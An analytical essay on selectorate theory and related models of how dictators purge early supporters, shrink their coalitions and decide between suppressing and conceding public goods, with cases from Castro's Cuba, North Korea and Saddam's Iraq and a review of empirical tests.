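Fidel Castro's rebels overthrew the Cuban dictator Fulgencio Batista in January 1959. Melnick and colleagues use Castro's first cabinet as an example of early replacement. By their count, two of the 21 original ministers were out by the end of the year, and Castro replaced four more in 1960. Taken literally, these figures contradict the model, because the rate of loss should have fallen but instead rose from about 10 percent of ministers in the first year to 21 percent of the remainder in the second.

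Contemporary records suggest that the count for 1959 is much too low. The State Department's *Despatch From the Embassy in Cuba to the Department of State* of January 1959 lists fifteen cabinet members. According to the magazine Time, the prime minister, José Miró Cardona, resigned in February and Castro took the post himself, then dismissed five ministers in a single late-night meeting in June. Four of those five were on the embassy's list. The embassy's *Telegram From the Embassy in Cuba to the Department of State* reports that a close associate of Castro's brother Raúl replaced the labour minister in October. Two more ministers left in November. At least eight of the original fifteen had left the cabinet within eleven months.

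The model predicts this heavy early turnover, which was faster than the turnover in the table. But a high rate in the first year does not show that the rate fell afterwards, and the reasons for the dismissals only partly fit the model.

Most of the ministers who left had quarrelled with Castro over policy. The June dismissals followed a dispute about a law that confiscated large farms. The agriculture minister, Humberto Sorí Marín, had publicly criticised land reform, which he was responsible for carrying out. In October, the army commander Huber Matos resigned in protest at growing communist influence, and Castro had him arrested. Manuel Ray, the minister of public works, and Faustino Pérez, who was in charge of recovering stolen public funds, objected to how Castro had treated Matos. Both had left office by 26 November.

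Nearly all of these people were moderates, and they left in clusters after particular decisions. If Castro had merely been finding out whom he got on with, the departures would probably have been more random in both who left and when. Ideology seems to explain the pattern better. The theory can accommodate this because affinity covers any reason a ruler has for preferring one supporter to another, including shared politics. Such a broad definition also makes the theory hard to test on a single case, since almost any dismissal can count as the discovery of low affinity.

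There is better evidence that both sides hide their views. Sorí Marín and the treasury minister, Rufo López Fresquet, opposed the land law but went along with it to keep some influence, according to embassy reports in the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Ray's resignation took effect on 20 November, but Castro's government waited six days to announce it while it looked for a way to disguise the disagreement, the embassy reported in the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Cuba to the Department of State* of 26 November.

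But in Cuba the supporters were also learning about the ruler. Ray himself offered to resign when the government decided to bring back revolutionary tribunals. A tobacco farmer and former supporter told a rally in June that Castro had fooled them. Melnick and colleagues rule this out by assuming that a supporter's opinion of the ruler gives no information about the ruler's opinion of the supporter. They suggest that a model could equally have the ruler learn who is disloyal. Explaining Cuba may require a third model, in which people who joined a broad movement against a dictator discover what its leader wants to do next.

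Some of the sorting also happened immediately, as in the original theory. Several groups that had opposed Batista, including a student revolutionary organisation, got no seats in the January cabinet, and the embassy expected their exclusion to cause trouble. A year later, Time's *CUBA* (1960) reported that Castro had quietly destroyed his own 26 July Movement, where the moderates were strongest, and given the new land reform institute the job of remaking the country. The article recalled a remark by the Yugoslav theorist Milovan Djilas that a communist revolutionary's first duty is to destroy the political force that brought him to power and replace it with a bureaucracy rich in patronage. His remark describes the move from a transitional to a long-term coalition, which was first modelled decades later.

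A cabinet list, however, is only a rough guide to the winning coalition. The embassy thought that Roberto Agramonte, the foreign minister whom Castro dismissed in June, owed his post to his value as a symbol, so his departure can't have endangered the government much. Matos, who commanded troops in Camagüey province, was probably much closer to being essential, but he does not appear in any count of ministers. In October, Raúl Castro took charge of a new ministry that controlled the army, navy, air force and police. Replacing ministers became much less risky after that.

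### Jang Song-thaek

The paper's other example is Jang Song-thaek, the uncle of North Korea's ruler Kim Jong Un. Melnick and colleagues describe him as instrumental in bringing Kim to power and say that Kim ousted him about a year after consolidating his hold. Kim succeeded his father in December 2011, and North Korean state media announced Jang's removal and execution in December 2013. The timing fits if Kim spent his first year consolidating power. But Kim inherited his position, so the case is better evidence of how a new ruler may treat an important early backer than of what happens after a seizure of power.

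Kim may have removed his uncle Jang because he needed him less after two years in power. Gradual learning is a less natural explanation, since Kim presumably knew something about his uncle before taking office. A new ruler in his twenties had use for an experienced relative who could vouch for him to the party and the army, and an established ruler had less. State media accused Jang of building his own faction and plotting a coup. A regime would say that in any case, but Jang's seniority made him a plausible rival, and the paper allows that Kim may have removed him because of his earlier role.

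Rivalry and distrust lead to different predictions about which supporters a ruler will remove. In the 2026 model, a supporter's chance of dismissal depends on whether the ruler wants him around, not on how powerful he is. If rulers mainly fear rivals, the most powerful early allies should be in the greatest danger, and the ruler should wait to strike until they are no longer essential. Jang's fate looks more like the removal of a rival, though little about it is public. Sorí Marín and Ray, who had no comparable power base, look more like allies distrusted for their politics.

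Both explanations also help explain why some of the worst purges came late, which the model handles badly. In the model, the risk of replacement can only fall with time, because a supporter's standing never changes and the ruler never forgets. But Stalin had ruled for about a decade when he turned on much of the Politburo in the late 1930s. Mao had been in power for seventeen years, and the Great Leap Forward had ended in disaster, when he began the Cultural Revolution, which Egorov and Sonin describe as a successful attempt to renew his coalition. Real rulers can come to distrust people they once liked, especially after a failure that gives those people a reason to want a different ruler.

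### Loyalty and competence

In the 2026 model, a ruler loses nothing by replacing an unwanted supporter. The ruler benefits from survival, unspent revenue and being among friends, and a friend does the job as well as anyone else. In real ministries and armies, ability varies, so a ruler who promotes on trust alone may end up with people who cannot do what the regime needs.

In the research that Egorov and Sonin survey, some of it their own, a ruler needs an adviser who can tell a real threat from a false alarm. A capable adviser is better at spotting a change in the public mood or a coming invasion, but also at recognising when the ruler is weak enough to betray. Less capable advisers are therefore safer to employ, even when talented ones are available. Cautious rulers surround themselves with loyal mediocrities and so hear little that is accurate. Egorov and Sonin mention two badly informed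 decisions as examples, Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands under Leopoldo Galtieri and Nicolae Ceaușescu's calling of the December 1989 mass meeting that helped bring down his government in Romania.

Under this argument, rulers have reason to distrust able supporters because they are more dangerous, so each round of replacement should lower supporters' average ability. If competence and affinity were unrelated, replacements would on average be about as able as the people they replaced.

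Osmani Cienfuegos, who succeeded Ray in Cuba, may be an example. He had studied architecture and worked as a draftsman, and the American embassy judged him hard-working but without significant qualifications for the post. In the same week, Castro replaced the head of the national bank, Felipe Pazos, with Che Guevara. Pazos had been complaining that other parts of the government were undoing his efforts to protect the country's finances. The embassy was hardly neutral, since its diplomats were looking for communists and regretted losing their contacts. Not every departure was a loss of talent either, since the diplomats had thought Agramonte far from brilliant.

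Larger studies of China give the trade-off firmer support, as Egorov and Sonin recount. Bai and Zhou found that the Cultural Revolution replaced the most competent members of the elite with mediocre substitutes. Victor Shih coined the phrase "coalition of the weak" for Mao's appointments in his last years. The evidence for the period after Mao's death is mixed. Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim found that job rotation and internal promotion had allowed the party to avoid the trap, while Shih, Adolph and Liu found that nepotism played a large part in promotions at the highest level.

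The balance between loyalty and competence can also shift with the threat a ruler faces. Daniel Mattingly examined 12,000 appointments in the Chinese army and found that the regime favoured politically loyal officers over those with combat experience when its worries shifted from foreign enemies to domestic ones. A ruler who has just seized power usually has more to fear from the country's own army than from foreign enemies, and so has the strongest reason to choose loyalty in the first years, when the government is also least experienced.

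## How can a ruler shrink the coalition without being overthrown by it?

A ruler who replaces forty of a hundred supporters still needs a hundred. In selectorate theory, every ruler would prefer to need fewer, because that would save more. But the supporters the ruler wants to drop can still bring the ruler down, and a single defector may be enough. A supporter who learns in advance that he will be dropped has good reason to contact a rival before it happens.

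Dismissing people is also not enough to shrink the coalition, since a new garrison commander could bring the ruler down as easily as the old one. To lower W, the ruler has to remove the power that went with the post, for instance by moving the garrison away or putting it under someone who is already essential. Castro probably did something like this when he put the armed services and the police under his brother.

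### What insiders gain from a smaller coalition

Some insiders would also like a smaller coalition. In a 2008 numerical example by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, an insider's benefits fall steeply as the coalition grows from a handful of people, reach their lowest point at W = 377 and then rise slowly. Each extra member dilutes the private goods but also weakens the loyalty norm, so the ruler has to spend more. Dilution has the larger effect until the coalition reaches that size.

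The figure of 377 has no meaning outside their example. In the square-root version of the basic model, an insider's benefit per round is √(m(W+p)/(pW)), where m is the ruler's spending and p is the price of public goods. Substituting the spending needed for survival, and assuming that the selectorate is much larger than the coalition, puts the low point at

**W = p/(3δ−1)**

With p = 1,000 and δ = 0.9, this is about 590. As in the earlier comparison of four coalitions, the table assumes a selectorate of one million and revenue of $1 billion a round. The last column is an index in which an insider's benefit in a coalition of 100 equals 100.

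| W | Pay per insider | Public goods | Benefit to an insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | $15 | $945 million | 270 |
| 10,000 | $2,800 | $277 million | 160 |
| 1,000 | $16,600 | $17 million | 71 |
| 590 | $24,000 | $8 million | 68 |
| 100 | $108,000 | $1.1 million | 100 |
| 50 | $208,000 | $0.5 million | 133 |

A ruler who cuts the coalition from 10,000 to 1,000 keeps an extra $272 million a round. An insider who was certain to survive that cut would still lose more than half of his benefits, because his higher pay doesn't make up for the lost public goods. He would gain only if the coalition shrank to about 32. Even the ruler's favourites should therefore resist the cuts that are worth most to the ruler.

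Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) argue that insiders do worst in middle-sized coalitions, so they could gain from either a larger or a smaller one. They expect institutions with coalitions of that size to be short-lived.

Below the low point, the ruler and the surviving members both gain from a smaller coalition. Shrinking it from 100 to 50 raises each survivor's benefit by a third, but saves the ruler less than $1 million a round out of revenue of $1 billion. A ruler who purges a coalition this small probably does it for safety rather than money.

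### Why members still oppose the cut

That cut would remove half of the hundred insiders, and each of them would lose about 94 percent of his benefits. How members respond depends on what they know about the ruler's affinities. If they know how he ranks them all, the member at the bottom knows he will be dropped and will defect at the first sign of a purge. The ruler therefore has reason to hide the ranking, and his supporters have no reason to believe any assurances about it.

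If the ranking is hidden, each member has to weigh the odds of being dropped. In a cut from 100 members to 50, each has an even chance of surviving, and the average benefit falls from 100 to 69. A member would need about a 74 percent chance of survival to accept the cut. Even dropping ten of the 100 members lowers the average benefit by 5.5 percent, although it raises the survivors' benefits by 4 percent. The average falls because the survivors divide slightly less money in total than the old coalition did, and their extra pay is worth less to them than the lost pay was to the members who were dropped.

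Bueno de Mesquita and Smith reach the same general conclusion, that members on average oppose purges even when the survivors would gain. A ruler might overcome this opposition if most members overrated their own standing, as courtiers often do, but the model assumes they judge their chances of surviving a purge correctly.

One inference from selectorate theory is that a ruler has to present the purge as an accomplished fact. Before anyone can respond, the victims must have lost their power to retaliate, and the remaining coalition members must know that they are safe. Their gains from the purge then give them a reason to support the ruler.

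The danger of a revolution can also make insiders less resistant to shrinking the coalition. In the 2008 model, some rulers respond to the danger by cutting public goods, which makes insiders worse off even if nobody loses their place in the coalition. An insider's risk of being purged is unchanged, but those who survive now have more to gain from a smaller coalition.

### Saddam Hussein's meeting of 22 July 1979

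Bueno de Mesquita and Smith give the example of Saddam Hussein, who became president of Iraq on 16 July 1979 when his predecessor retired, officially because of ill health. Six days later he called the country's leading figures to a meeting, had it filmed and announced that he had discovered a plot, which is widely thought to have been invented. He then had 68 alleged plotters named one at a time and told each to leave the room. As people realised what was happening, they became more reluctant to go, and armed guards had to escort them out. Those who remained cheered for Saddam. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith report that the regime later executed 22 of the 68.

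Reports from the time mostly support these figures. The Press' *Arrests indicate big struggle for power in Iraq* (1979), printed on 2 August, gave a Beirut newspaper's early count of 36 arrests. A week later, Gulf News reported that a special tribunal had sentenced 22 people to death and that firing squads had executed 21 of them, all senior officials, including a deputy prime minister. The tribunal sentenced the other man, who had escaped, in his absence. It also sent 33 people to prison and released 13, making 68 in total. A later article, The Conversation's *Saddam Hussein*, gives a lower figure of 50 names called out, in a room of about a hundred people.

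The insiders lacked their usual means of defence because they were in one hall, away from their offices and troops, with guards who answered to Saddam. The names were read one by one, so anyone not yet called could hope that the list was about to end, and objecting would probably have got him added to it. Some accounts add that Saddam made party members serve on the firing squads, which would have made his enemies unlikely to accept them.

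Surprise only partly explains why the purge succeeded. Saddam had effectively run the party for some time before he became president, because his predecessor was ill. An outsider who had seized power six days earlier could hardly have counted on the guards. It is also unclear how much the coalition shrank. The victims included five members of the Revolutionary Command Council, the country's highest body, and if their successors had the same power to bring Saddam down, the purge changed the coalition's members without making it smaller.

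### Coalitions that refuse to shrink

Coalition members other than the ruler can also start a purge. In 2008, Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin published a theory of coalition formation in non-democracies in which any group of members can eliminate the rest if its combined power is greater. The survivors share the state's income in proportion to their power, unless some of them go on to eliminate others. Nobody can make a binding promise not to carry out further eliminations. Everyone knows how powerful everyone else is, so purges don't depend on surprise.

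*Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) explains the theory with a small example. A coalition of two always collapses, because the stronger member eliminates the weaker. Suppose instead that a coalition has three members, A, B and C, with power of 3, 4 and 5. A and B could eliminate C, since together they have 7 against 5. But B would then eliminate A, so A refuses. The other two pairs fail for the same reason, so all three members stay.

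Now add D, who has power of 10. D is stronger than any two of the others together, so if two of them joined D against the third, D could then eliminate them both. A, B and C have a combined power of 12, which is enough to eliminate D, and they know that their coalition of three will hold afterwards. They therefore eliminate D, the strongest member, and A's share of the income rises from 14 to 25 percent.

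Acemoglu and his co-authors compare D to Lavrentiy Beria, the Soviet security chief, whom the rest of the Politburo eliminated after Stalin's death. The comparison becomes more interesting with Stalin included as a fifth member with power of 20. The other four have 22 and could eliminate him, but Beria would be next, so he refuses. Stalin could eliminate the others with the help of any one of them, but that person would also be next. All five are stuck with each other until Stalin dies, at which point Beria is in danger. (The numbers were obviously chosen to fit the story.)

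When members have almost equal power, the same reasoning makes coalitions of 1, 3, 7 and 15 stable. A coalition of seven can't shrink directly to three, because three members are weaker than the other four. Any group of four, five or six would be strong enough to purge the rest, but it would then shrink to three, so the members who expected to be purged next would not join. So a stable coalition can be much larger than the smallest one that could hold power.

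Acemoglu and his co-authors disagree with selectorate theory about whether people who survive a purge are safe afterwards. In the 2008 selectorate model, people the ruler keeps can rely on their places, so they have reason to cheer once the victims have gone. In Acemoglu and his co-authors' model, surviving one purge gives no protection against the next, so members who understand this will try to block the first. The cheering of Saddam's audience doesn't show which theory is right, because frightened people would have cheered under either.

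There is some evidence that powerful members are especially at risk. In *To Purge or Not to Purge?*, Goldring and Matthews (2023) studied individual members of dictatorships' elites and found that dictators were more likely to purge the first generation, whose members had enough power to negotiate their own roles. This roughly fits the example with D, although a ruler who simply feared rivals would do the same.

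### When allies can punish the ruler

Members who cannot block a purge from inside may still be able to rebel. Boix and Svolik, in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, argue that power-sharing lasts only while the threat of rebellion is credible. In their model, the dictator is too weak to rule alone and so promises allies a share of the benefits of government. The allies cannot see all the accounts, so when a payment does not arrive, they may not know whether the ruler is cheating or the country has had a bad year. They can punish the ruler only by joining a challenger.

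Each ally makes this choice without knowing exactly what the challenger has offered or what the other allies have heard. Four quantities matter:

- **b** is what the ruler pays an ally.
- **θ** is what the challenger offers.
- **r** is the punishment for joining a rebellion that fails.
- **ρ\*** is the share of allies who must join for the rebellion to succeed.

An ally who is exactly undecided cannot tell whether the others are more tempted or less, and so treats every turnout as equally likely. The rebellion then fails with probability ρ\*. Staying loyal is worth ρ\*b on average, because the ruler pays only if he survives, and joining is worth θ − ρ\*r. The ally therefore rebels when

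**θ > ρ\*(b + r)**

(The model lets rebels keep the challenger's reward even in defeat, which seems optimistic for anyone facing a firing squad.)

If the ruler stops paying, b falls to zero and a smaller offer is enough to start a rebellion. But the offer must be larger when more allies have to join for the rebellion to succeed. If the punishment for failure is 2, an unpaid ally will rebel for any offer above 1 when half of the allies are enough, but only for an offer above 1.8 when nine tenths must join. A ruler who has gained direct control of more troops and money probably needs fewer loyal allies to survive a rebellion, which raises ρ\* and makes it safer to break a promise.

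Legislatures, politburos and ruling councils help allies keep watch on the ruler. When these bodies meet regularly and follow known rules, allies are less likely to mistake a bad year for cheating by the ruler, which can prevent a pointless rebellion. Boix and Svolik predict that rulers will abandon such bodies once the balance of power has tipped far enough in their favour. Members should therefore worry if a council stops meeting, though by then they may be too weak to do much about it. Boix and Svolik find support for their prediction in the history of the Soviet Politburo and in data on legislatures, although the data rely on rough indicators of power, such as a country's dependence on a few exports.

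### Do rulers purge when they are in danger or when they are safe?

In their 2022 article, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith predict that a ruler who faces a high risk of a coup will purge and reduce W. Since the ruler acts before the plotters do, many of the coups that seemed most likely never take place.

Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, makes the opposite prediction, because a purge can provoke the coup it was meant to prevent. Milton Obote tried to weaken his army commander, Idi Amin, who overthrew him in 1971. In Pakistan in 1999, Nawaz Sharif dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad, and the army removed Sharif within 17 hours. A ruler who already faces strong plotters would take a great risk by moving against them.

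Sudduth's model has two periods. In the first, the elite could carry out a successful coup with probability p₁. The ruler chooses how hard to purge, and the elite then decides whether to strike. If it waits, its chance of success in the second period would have been p₂, but the purge reduces this to p₂/(1+c), where c is the severity of the purge. The ruler chooses the harshest purge that the elite will tolerate:

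**c = p₂/p₁ − 1**

Suppose that a coup by the elite would succeed with probability 0.2 in the first period (p₁) and, without a purge, 0.5 in the second (p₂). The ruler can set the level of the purge, c, at 1.5, which stops the elite from recovering and keeps its chance at 0.2 in the second period. The elite accepts this because a coup now would be no more likely to succeed than one later. If the elite is stronger now than it will be later, any purge would provoke a coup, so the ruler does not purge it.

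According to Sudduth, a successful coup produces this kind of temporary weakness. It shows that enough armed people support the new ruler, which makes others afraid to join a counter-coup. As time passes, this information becomes outdated and potential plotters regain confidence. After Gaafar Nimeiry took power in Sudan in 1969, he dismissed three of the officers who had helped him. One of them, Major el Atta, organised a coup, but other officers refused to join and it failed.

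To test the argument, Sudduth used news reports to record purges of military and security elites under 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. Purges took place in 320 of 3,200 leader-years, or one in ten. Sudduth left out dismissals for incompetence and the punishment of officers who had resisted the ruler's own coup.

Dictators who had come to power by a coup were safer from further coups at first and purged more. Sudduth's estimates imply that in the first year their odds of losing office to another coup were about a third of other dictators' odds, while their odds of carrying out a purge were three times as high. By the sixth year, the difference in coup risk had disappeared and their odds of a purge were only 1.4 times as high. Dictators who had taken office in other ways were most at risk of a coup at the start, when they purged least.

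This last result is some evidence against the idea that every new ruler replaces supporters early while learning whom to trust. Sudduth uses it to argue against a related claim, that new rulers purge to strengthen the loyalty norm. However, the data cover only soldiers and security chiefs whom the ruler seems to have removed for political reasons, so a new president who quietly replaced half the cabinet would not appear in them.

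Sudduth also compared each ruler's estimated coup risk with the usual level in the same country. When the risk was one percentage point lower, the odds of a purge were roughly a tenth higher, and rulers were more likely to remove the highest-ranking officers. Cause and effect are hard to separate because the risk estimates are based on successful coups. If purges in a ruler's early years prevented some coups, they would have helped make those years look safe.

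Sudduth doubts that secrecy explains how rulers get away with purges, because many purges are public. Saddam, for example, often announced the names of disloyal officers in front of their colleagues. But the surprise Bueno de Mesquita and Smith describe requires secrecy only until the arrests begin, and a film of the event can be useful afterwards. Sudduth also excludes large violent purges that disable the elite at once, arguing that they are rare and require a ruler who already controls the secret police, as Saddam seems to have done.

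The two predictions are compatible if they refer to dangers at different times. In Sudduth's formula, a purge is harsher when the future threat p₂ is higher, provided the present threat p₁ is low. A ruler who expects a coup next year, but sees that the officers could not carry one out this month, should purge now. The period after a failed coup is perhaps the clearest case, because the plotters have revealed their hostility and their weakness. In Sudduth's data, dictators who had survived a coup attempt had about twice the odds of carrying out a purge.

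Some of the evidence does not fit this reconciliation. If long-term danger encouraged purges, they should be more common in countries where the risk of a coup is usually high, but Sudduth finds that they are less common there. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith describe their 2022 analysis as expanding on Sudduth's work, but they measure changes in W estimated from a country's institutions, while Sudduth counts removals, whether or not the ruler appoints successors with the same power. Baturo and Olar warn that research on autocrats sometimes conflates purges with reshuffles. The distinction matters because a ruler could purge the army every year and still need the support of just as many generals.

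## When does a ruler give the public more instead?

Purges protect a ruler from insiders, but people outside the winning coalition can also bring down a government by revolting. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's 2008 article (in print 2009) adds this danger to the basic model. In each round, the ruler must first beat a challenger who works within the existing rules. If the ruler survives, a revolutionary invites half of the residents, all from outside the coalition, to overthrow the system and set up one with a winning coalition of half the population.

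Public goods now have three effects. People enjoy them, as before. They also make people more productive, since healthy and informed workers who can travel freely earn more, and the ruler can tax what they earn. Some public goods, such as a free press, freedom of assembly and easy communication, also help people organise. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith call these coordination goods in a companion paper, *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*. Someone who wants to join a demonstration in the next town can't do so if she never hears of it or has no way to get there.

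### The ruler's budget

A ruler can spend no more than the government takes in:

**R + N·τ·f(g) ≥ p·g + W·z**

- **R** is free resources, such as oil income or foreign aid, which arrive whether or not the population works.
- **N·τ·f(g)** is tax revenue. There are N residents, each produces f(g) when the ruler supplies g units of public goods, and the ruler takes a share τ. (The article writes the tax rate as r.)
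- **p·g** is the cost of public goods at a price of p per unit. In the earlier calculations g stood for private pay, but here it means public goods.
- **W·z** is the cost of giving private goods worth z to each coalition member.

The difference between the two sides is the ruler's discretionary resources.

The article's illustration has 10,000 residents and a tax rate of one half. Output per person is √g, where g is the amount of public goods, and each unit of public goods costs 200. Taxes therefore bring in 5,000√g, and one more unit of public goods adds about 2,500/√g to that revenue. This is more than the unit costs until g reaches about 156, so even a ruler with no supporters to please would supply that much to increase revenue. A ruler who lived entirely on free resources, which could one day include revenue produced by AI, would not have this reason to supply public goods.

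### Why mid-sized coalitions face the most danger

People revolt when the expected gain exceeds the cost of taking part:

**π(g) × [V − v(g)/(1−δ)] > k**

Here π(g) is the chance that a revolt succeeds, which rises with g. V is the value of a successful revolution to someone who joins it, v(g)/(1−δ) is the value of staying quiet and living with the present public goods forever, and k is the cost of rebelling. In the illustration, k is 7 and δ is 0.5, so the value of staying quiet is 2√g. V is about 50.4.

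The article gives graphs and turning points for this example. The numbers in the next two tables come from solving the model with the same parameters.

| Public goods (g) | Value of staying quiet | Gain if a revolt succeeds | Chance of success | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 156 | 25.0 | 25.4 | 13% | 3.3 |
| 233 | 30.5 | 19.9 | 35% | 7.0 |
| 350 | 37.4 | 13.0 | 79% | 10.3 |
| 465 | 43.1 | 7.3 | 96% | 7.0 |
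| 550 | 46.9 | 3.5 | 99% | 3.5 |

A revolt is worthwhile only when people have between 233 and 465 units. Below that range they have a great deal to gain from a revolution but are too poorly organised to win one, and above it they would almost certainly win but are too comfortable to bother.

A ruler threatened only by insiders would supply more public goods as W grew, from 233 units at W = 39 to 465 at W = 662. Rulers with coalitions between those sizes therefore face a revolt if they supply these amounts. The numbers are specific to the example, but the pattern of revolt at intermediate coalition sizes follows from the two opposite effects of public goods on the decision to rebel.

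The condition leaves out free-riding. Someone who expected others to take the risk would stay home at any value of g, so the model probably overstates how readily discontent turns into revolt.

### Suppressing public goods or supplying more

A threatened ruler can prevent a revolt by cutting public goods to 233, which makes a revolt too likely to fail, or by raising them to 465, which makes a revolt not worth the trouble. Any level in between would still bring a revolt. The table shows what the ruler keeps each round under each policy, and what the ruler would keep if nobody could revolt.

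| W | Public goods if nobody could revolt | Kept if nobody could revolt | Kept after suppressing | Kept after conceding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 286 | 20,500 | 21,400 | 11,600 |
| 300 | 384 | 15,500 | 16,400 | 11,700 |
| 494 | 437 | 12,400 | 11,100 | 11,200 |
| 600 | 458 | 11,100 | 8,200 | 10,800 |

Conceding leaves the ruler with roughly the same amount whatever the size of the coalition (W). The ruler's payoff from suppression depends much more on W, because the ruler has to compensate every insider for the lost public goods. This is cheap with a hundred insiders but ruinous with six hundred. The two policies are equally good for the ruler at W = 494, so the ruler suppresses below that size and concedes above it.

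Suppression also strengthens the loyalty norm, because more of an insider's benefits then come as private goods. As a result, the ruler in the first two rows is slightly richer with a revolutionary threat than without one. A ruler who feared no revolt would gain if insiders expected few public goods in future, but would be tempted each round to go back to the cheaper mix, and the threat of revolt removes that temptation.

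A ruler who concedes has to satisfy both the public, which wants public goods, and a small coalition, which wants private ones. According to the companion paper, enlarging the coalition can solve this problem, because a larger coalition wants much the same things as the public. The ruler, the insiders and the outsiders may then all prefer a larger coalition, though they almost never agree on this without a threat of revolt. Concessions may also lead to further concessions, since a freer press makes the next protest easier to organise.

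The model has only one public good, so it cannot represent a ruler who opens clinics while closing newspapers. Real rulers can do this, and it seems an obvious way to keep people both content and disorganised. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith partly acknowledge this limitation in a note, where they write that public health depends much less strongly on free resources than coordination goods do. The model also leaves out force.

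### What oil and aid change

Countries rich in natural resources, especially undemocratic ones, tend to do worse than poorer neighbours, which economists call the "resource curse". The 2008 model offers a political explanation. Closing newspapers and restricting travel reduces what people produce, and therefore tax revenue, but it doesn't reduce oil income.

Free resources also give people more reason to revolt. A ruler with a small coalition keeps most of the oil money, whereas a democracy would spend much of it on the public, so V rises with R. Raising R from 1,000 to 20,000 in the illustration, or from about 1 percent of revenue to a fifth, has these effects:

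- The range of coalition sizes that face a revolt widens from 39–662 to roughly 10–925.
- A ruler who suppresses has to cut public goods further, to about 202 units instead of 233.
- With a hundred supporters, the advantage of suppressing over conceding doubles, from about 9,800 to 19,400 a round.
- The gain from shrinking the coalition from 300 to 100 while suppressing also doubles, from about 5,000 to 10,700.

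The last figure is why oil makes a smaller coalition more attractive. Suppression also weakens insiders' resistance to the cut, and it gives people outside the coalition no reason to object, because they receive the same 233 units (or 202) whether the ruler has 300 supporters or 100.

With the authors' own parameters, free resources lower the switching point slightly, from 494 to about 450, because a richer country's public also demands a bigger concession and insiders demand more compensation. The authors expect the opposite, and report that in their simulations free resources typically raise the switching point, so that suppression becomes the better choice for larger coalitions too. The case that oil encourages suppression is strong for rulers with small coalitions but weak for others.

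### What the tests found

To test these predictions, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith measured how coordination goods and institutions changed over five years in more than a hundred countries. Their index of coordination goods, covering 1972 to 1994, combines civil liberties, radios per person, large general strikes (as a sign of freedom of assembly) and whether the government published its tax revenue. They measured free resources by oil exports and foreign aid as shares of GDP. They counted the revolutionary threat as growing if demonstrations, riots, general strikes, assassination attempts and revolutions had on balance become more common over the previous five years.

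When a threat was growing, oil or aid worth 10 percent of GDP was associated with a fall of about a fifth of a standard deviation in coordination goods in countries with the smallest coalitions. It made no difference in countries with the largest coalitions, and the theory predicts both results.

The theory also predicts that free resources should have no such effect when the threat is receding. The results for aid fit that prediction, but those for oil do not. In small-coalition countries, oil exports worth 10 percent of GDP were associated with a fall in the index of 0.10 when the threat was growing and 0.14 when it was receding. Oil may therefore reduce freedom for reasons unrelated to revolts, or rulers with oil may suppress their critics without waiting for a protest.

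Under a growing threat, the same kind of oil income was associated with a fall in W of about 0.02. W is measured from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, so the average fall was less than a tenth of one step. Foreign aid was associated with democratisation under threat, but only where the coalition was already fairly large.

The companion paper asks whether these policies keep rulers in office. It measures protest over three years instead of five and adds a broader measure of free resources, the gap between government spending and tax revenue. (As described, that gap would also include borrowed money.) For leaders with the smallest coalitions, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that:

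- a one-standard-deviation rise in protest increased the risk of losing office by 20 to 30 percent;
- non-tax revenue worth 10 percent of GDP cut that risk by about half;
- oil exports worth 10 percent of GDP cut it by about 20 percent.

None of these had a clear effect on leaders with large coalitions. The result for oil is fairly weak, and neither oil nor aid has a statistically significant effect when both are in the model. The result for protest is no longer significant when the model controls for repression.

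The companion paper's best evidence on institutions is that oil changes the effect of protest. In countries with the smallest coalitions and no oil exports, a rise in protest was associated with a larger W three years later. The estimates imply that this effect disappears when oil exports reach about 6.4 percent of GDP and reverses above that. The pattern persists in comparisons of each country only with itself over time, which rule out many fixed differences between countries such as Saudi Arabia and Benin. But it does not appear for aid or total non-tax revenue, and the theory does not explain why oil should be different.

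Earthquakes offer a cleaner test of the danger a ruler faces from the public, because no ruler can prevent or predict one. They bring displaced people together and show how well the government copes. A serious earthquake raised protest by about a fifth of a standard deviation in countries with the smallest coalitions, but not in those with large ones. A one-step rise on a three-step scale of press freedom raised protest slightly more, so rulers who censor newspapers may well be right that a free press puts them at risk.

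Protest is a poor measure of the threat in the other tests. Successful suppression leaves few protests to count, as the authors admit. In the 2008 tests, general strikes also count towards both the index of coordination goods and the measure of the threat, so the index can fall when a wave of strikes ends, even if the ruler has banned nothing.

### Acemoglu and Robinson's explanation

*A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) gives the best-known rival account. In its model, a rich elite rules a poor majority until the poor threaten a revolution, which is most tempting in a recession, when there is less output to lose. The elite can offer to share its wealth, but the poor know that the offer will lapse once the recession ends. Giving them the vote is more believable because it lets them set future taxes.

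The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) published a one-round version of this argument when it awarded the pair a share of that year's economics prize. Suppose people could each earn 10 in the open economy. Under the elite, they hide in the informal economy, where they earn 6 and lose half of it to the elite, leaving them with 3. A revolution always succeeds but destroys part of the economy, so they revolt if more than 30 percent of the economy would survive.

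If 60 percent would survive a revolution, everyone would get 6 from one. The elite prefers to extend the vote, because in a democracy nobody taxes anyone and each person earns 10. If promises were binding, the elite would never democratise, because it could make a better deal with the commoners. With four commoners for each member of the elite and an even split of the gains, commoners would work openly and pay 1.5 each, leaving them with 8.5 and each member of the elite with 16. In this account, democracy exists because rulers cannot make binding promises, which is also why a plotter's promises to a tank commander are worthless.

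An elite's promise to the poor can be believable without giving them the vote if they are organised enough to threaten revolution often, because the elite then has to keep paying. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives the example of Germany in the 1880s, which built a basic welfare state without extending the franchise.

Both theories explain why rulers make concessions, but they disagree about who decides and what determines the decision. Acemoglu and Robinson's elite acts as one body, with no risk that its members will defect. The outcome depends largely on inequality. In a fairly equal society the elite can buy off unrest with temporary transfers, in a very unequal one it pays for an army instead, and democratisation is most likely in between. In selectorate theory the ruler has to satisfy insiders and the public at once, and the source of revenue matters more than how unequally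 people share it.

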